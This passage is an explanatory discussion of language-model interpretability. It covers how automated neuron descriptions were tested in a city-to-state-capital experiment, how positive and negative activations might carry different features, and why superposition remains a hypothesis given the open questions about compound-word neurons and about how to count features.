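In a second test, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, they selected 23 neurons with relevant descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing one of the "say a capital" neurons made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. But some descriptions did not match the task exactly. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that produces "Austin"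 responds to words ending in "un". Each of these neurons may have a single broader meaning, or it may have several meanings and the automatic description captured only one.

This model's architecture also affects chance collisions. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which can be negative, so its activation can be positive or negative. The "say a capital" neuron, for example, has its effect when its activation is negative. Positive activations of the same neuron could represent an unrelated feature. Two features can't share a ReLU neuron in this way without a bias, so benign collisions with opposite signs are more plausible in current language models than in older ReLU networks. Comparing the meanings of each neuron's positive and negative activations would be a direct way to look for them.

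### Superposition as a hypothesis

Surveys of the field treat superposition as a hypothesis, though researchers often treat it as an established fact about large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's core hypotheses. According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and Gavves consider several explanations of polysemanticity and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues present sparse autoencoders as the natural method for someone who accepts the hypothesis, so finding many units with them does not independently confirm it.

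Some evidence does not depend on autoencoders, but it has gaps too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined how early layers of Pythia models recognize compound words. Individual neurons responded to both a compound and unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of tokens. We would expect this if the compound had its own direction that overlaps with others. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron could instead represent a finer property, with the compound defined by having all three. The experiment also did not test whether the layer had more features than neurons.

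A more basic problem is that the number of features depends on what counts as one. Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional part of a language model's activations. If each day is a feature, the model stores seven features in two dimensions and they have to overlap, but if the day of the week is a single circular feature, it needs both dimensions and two are enough. Researchers still disagree about which description is right, and anyone counting features per neuron would have to settle such cases throughout the model.
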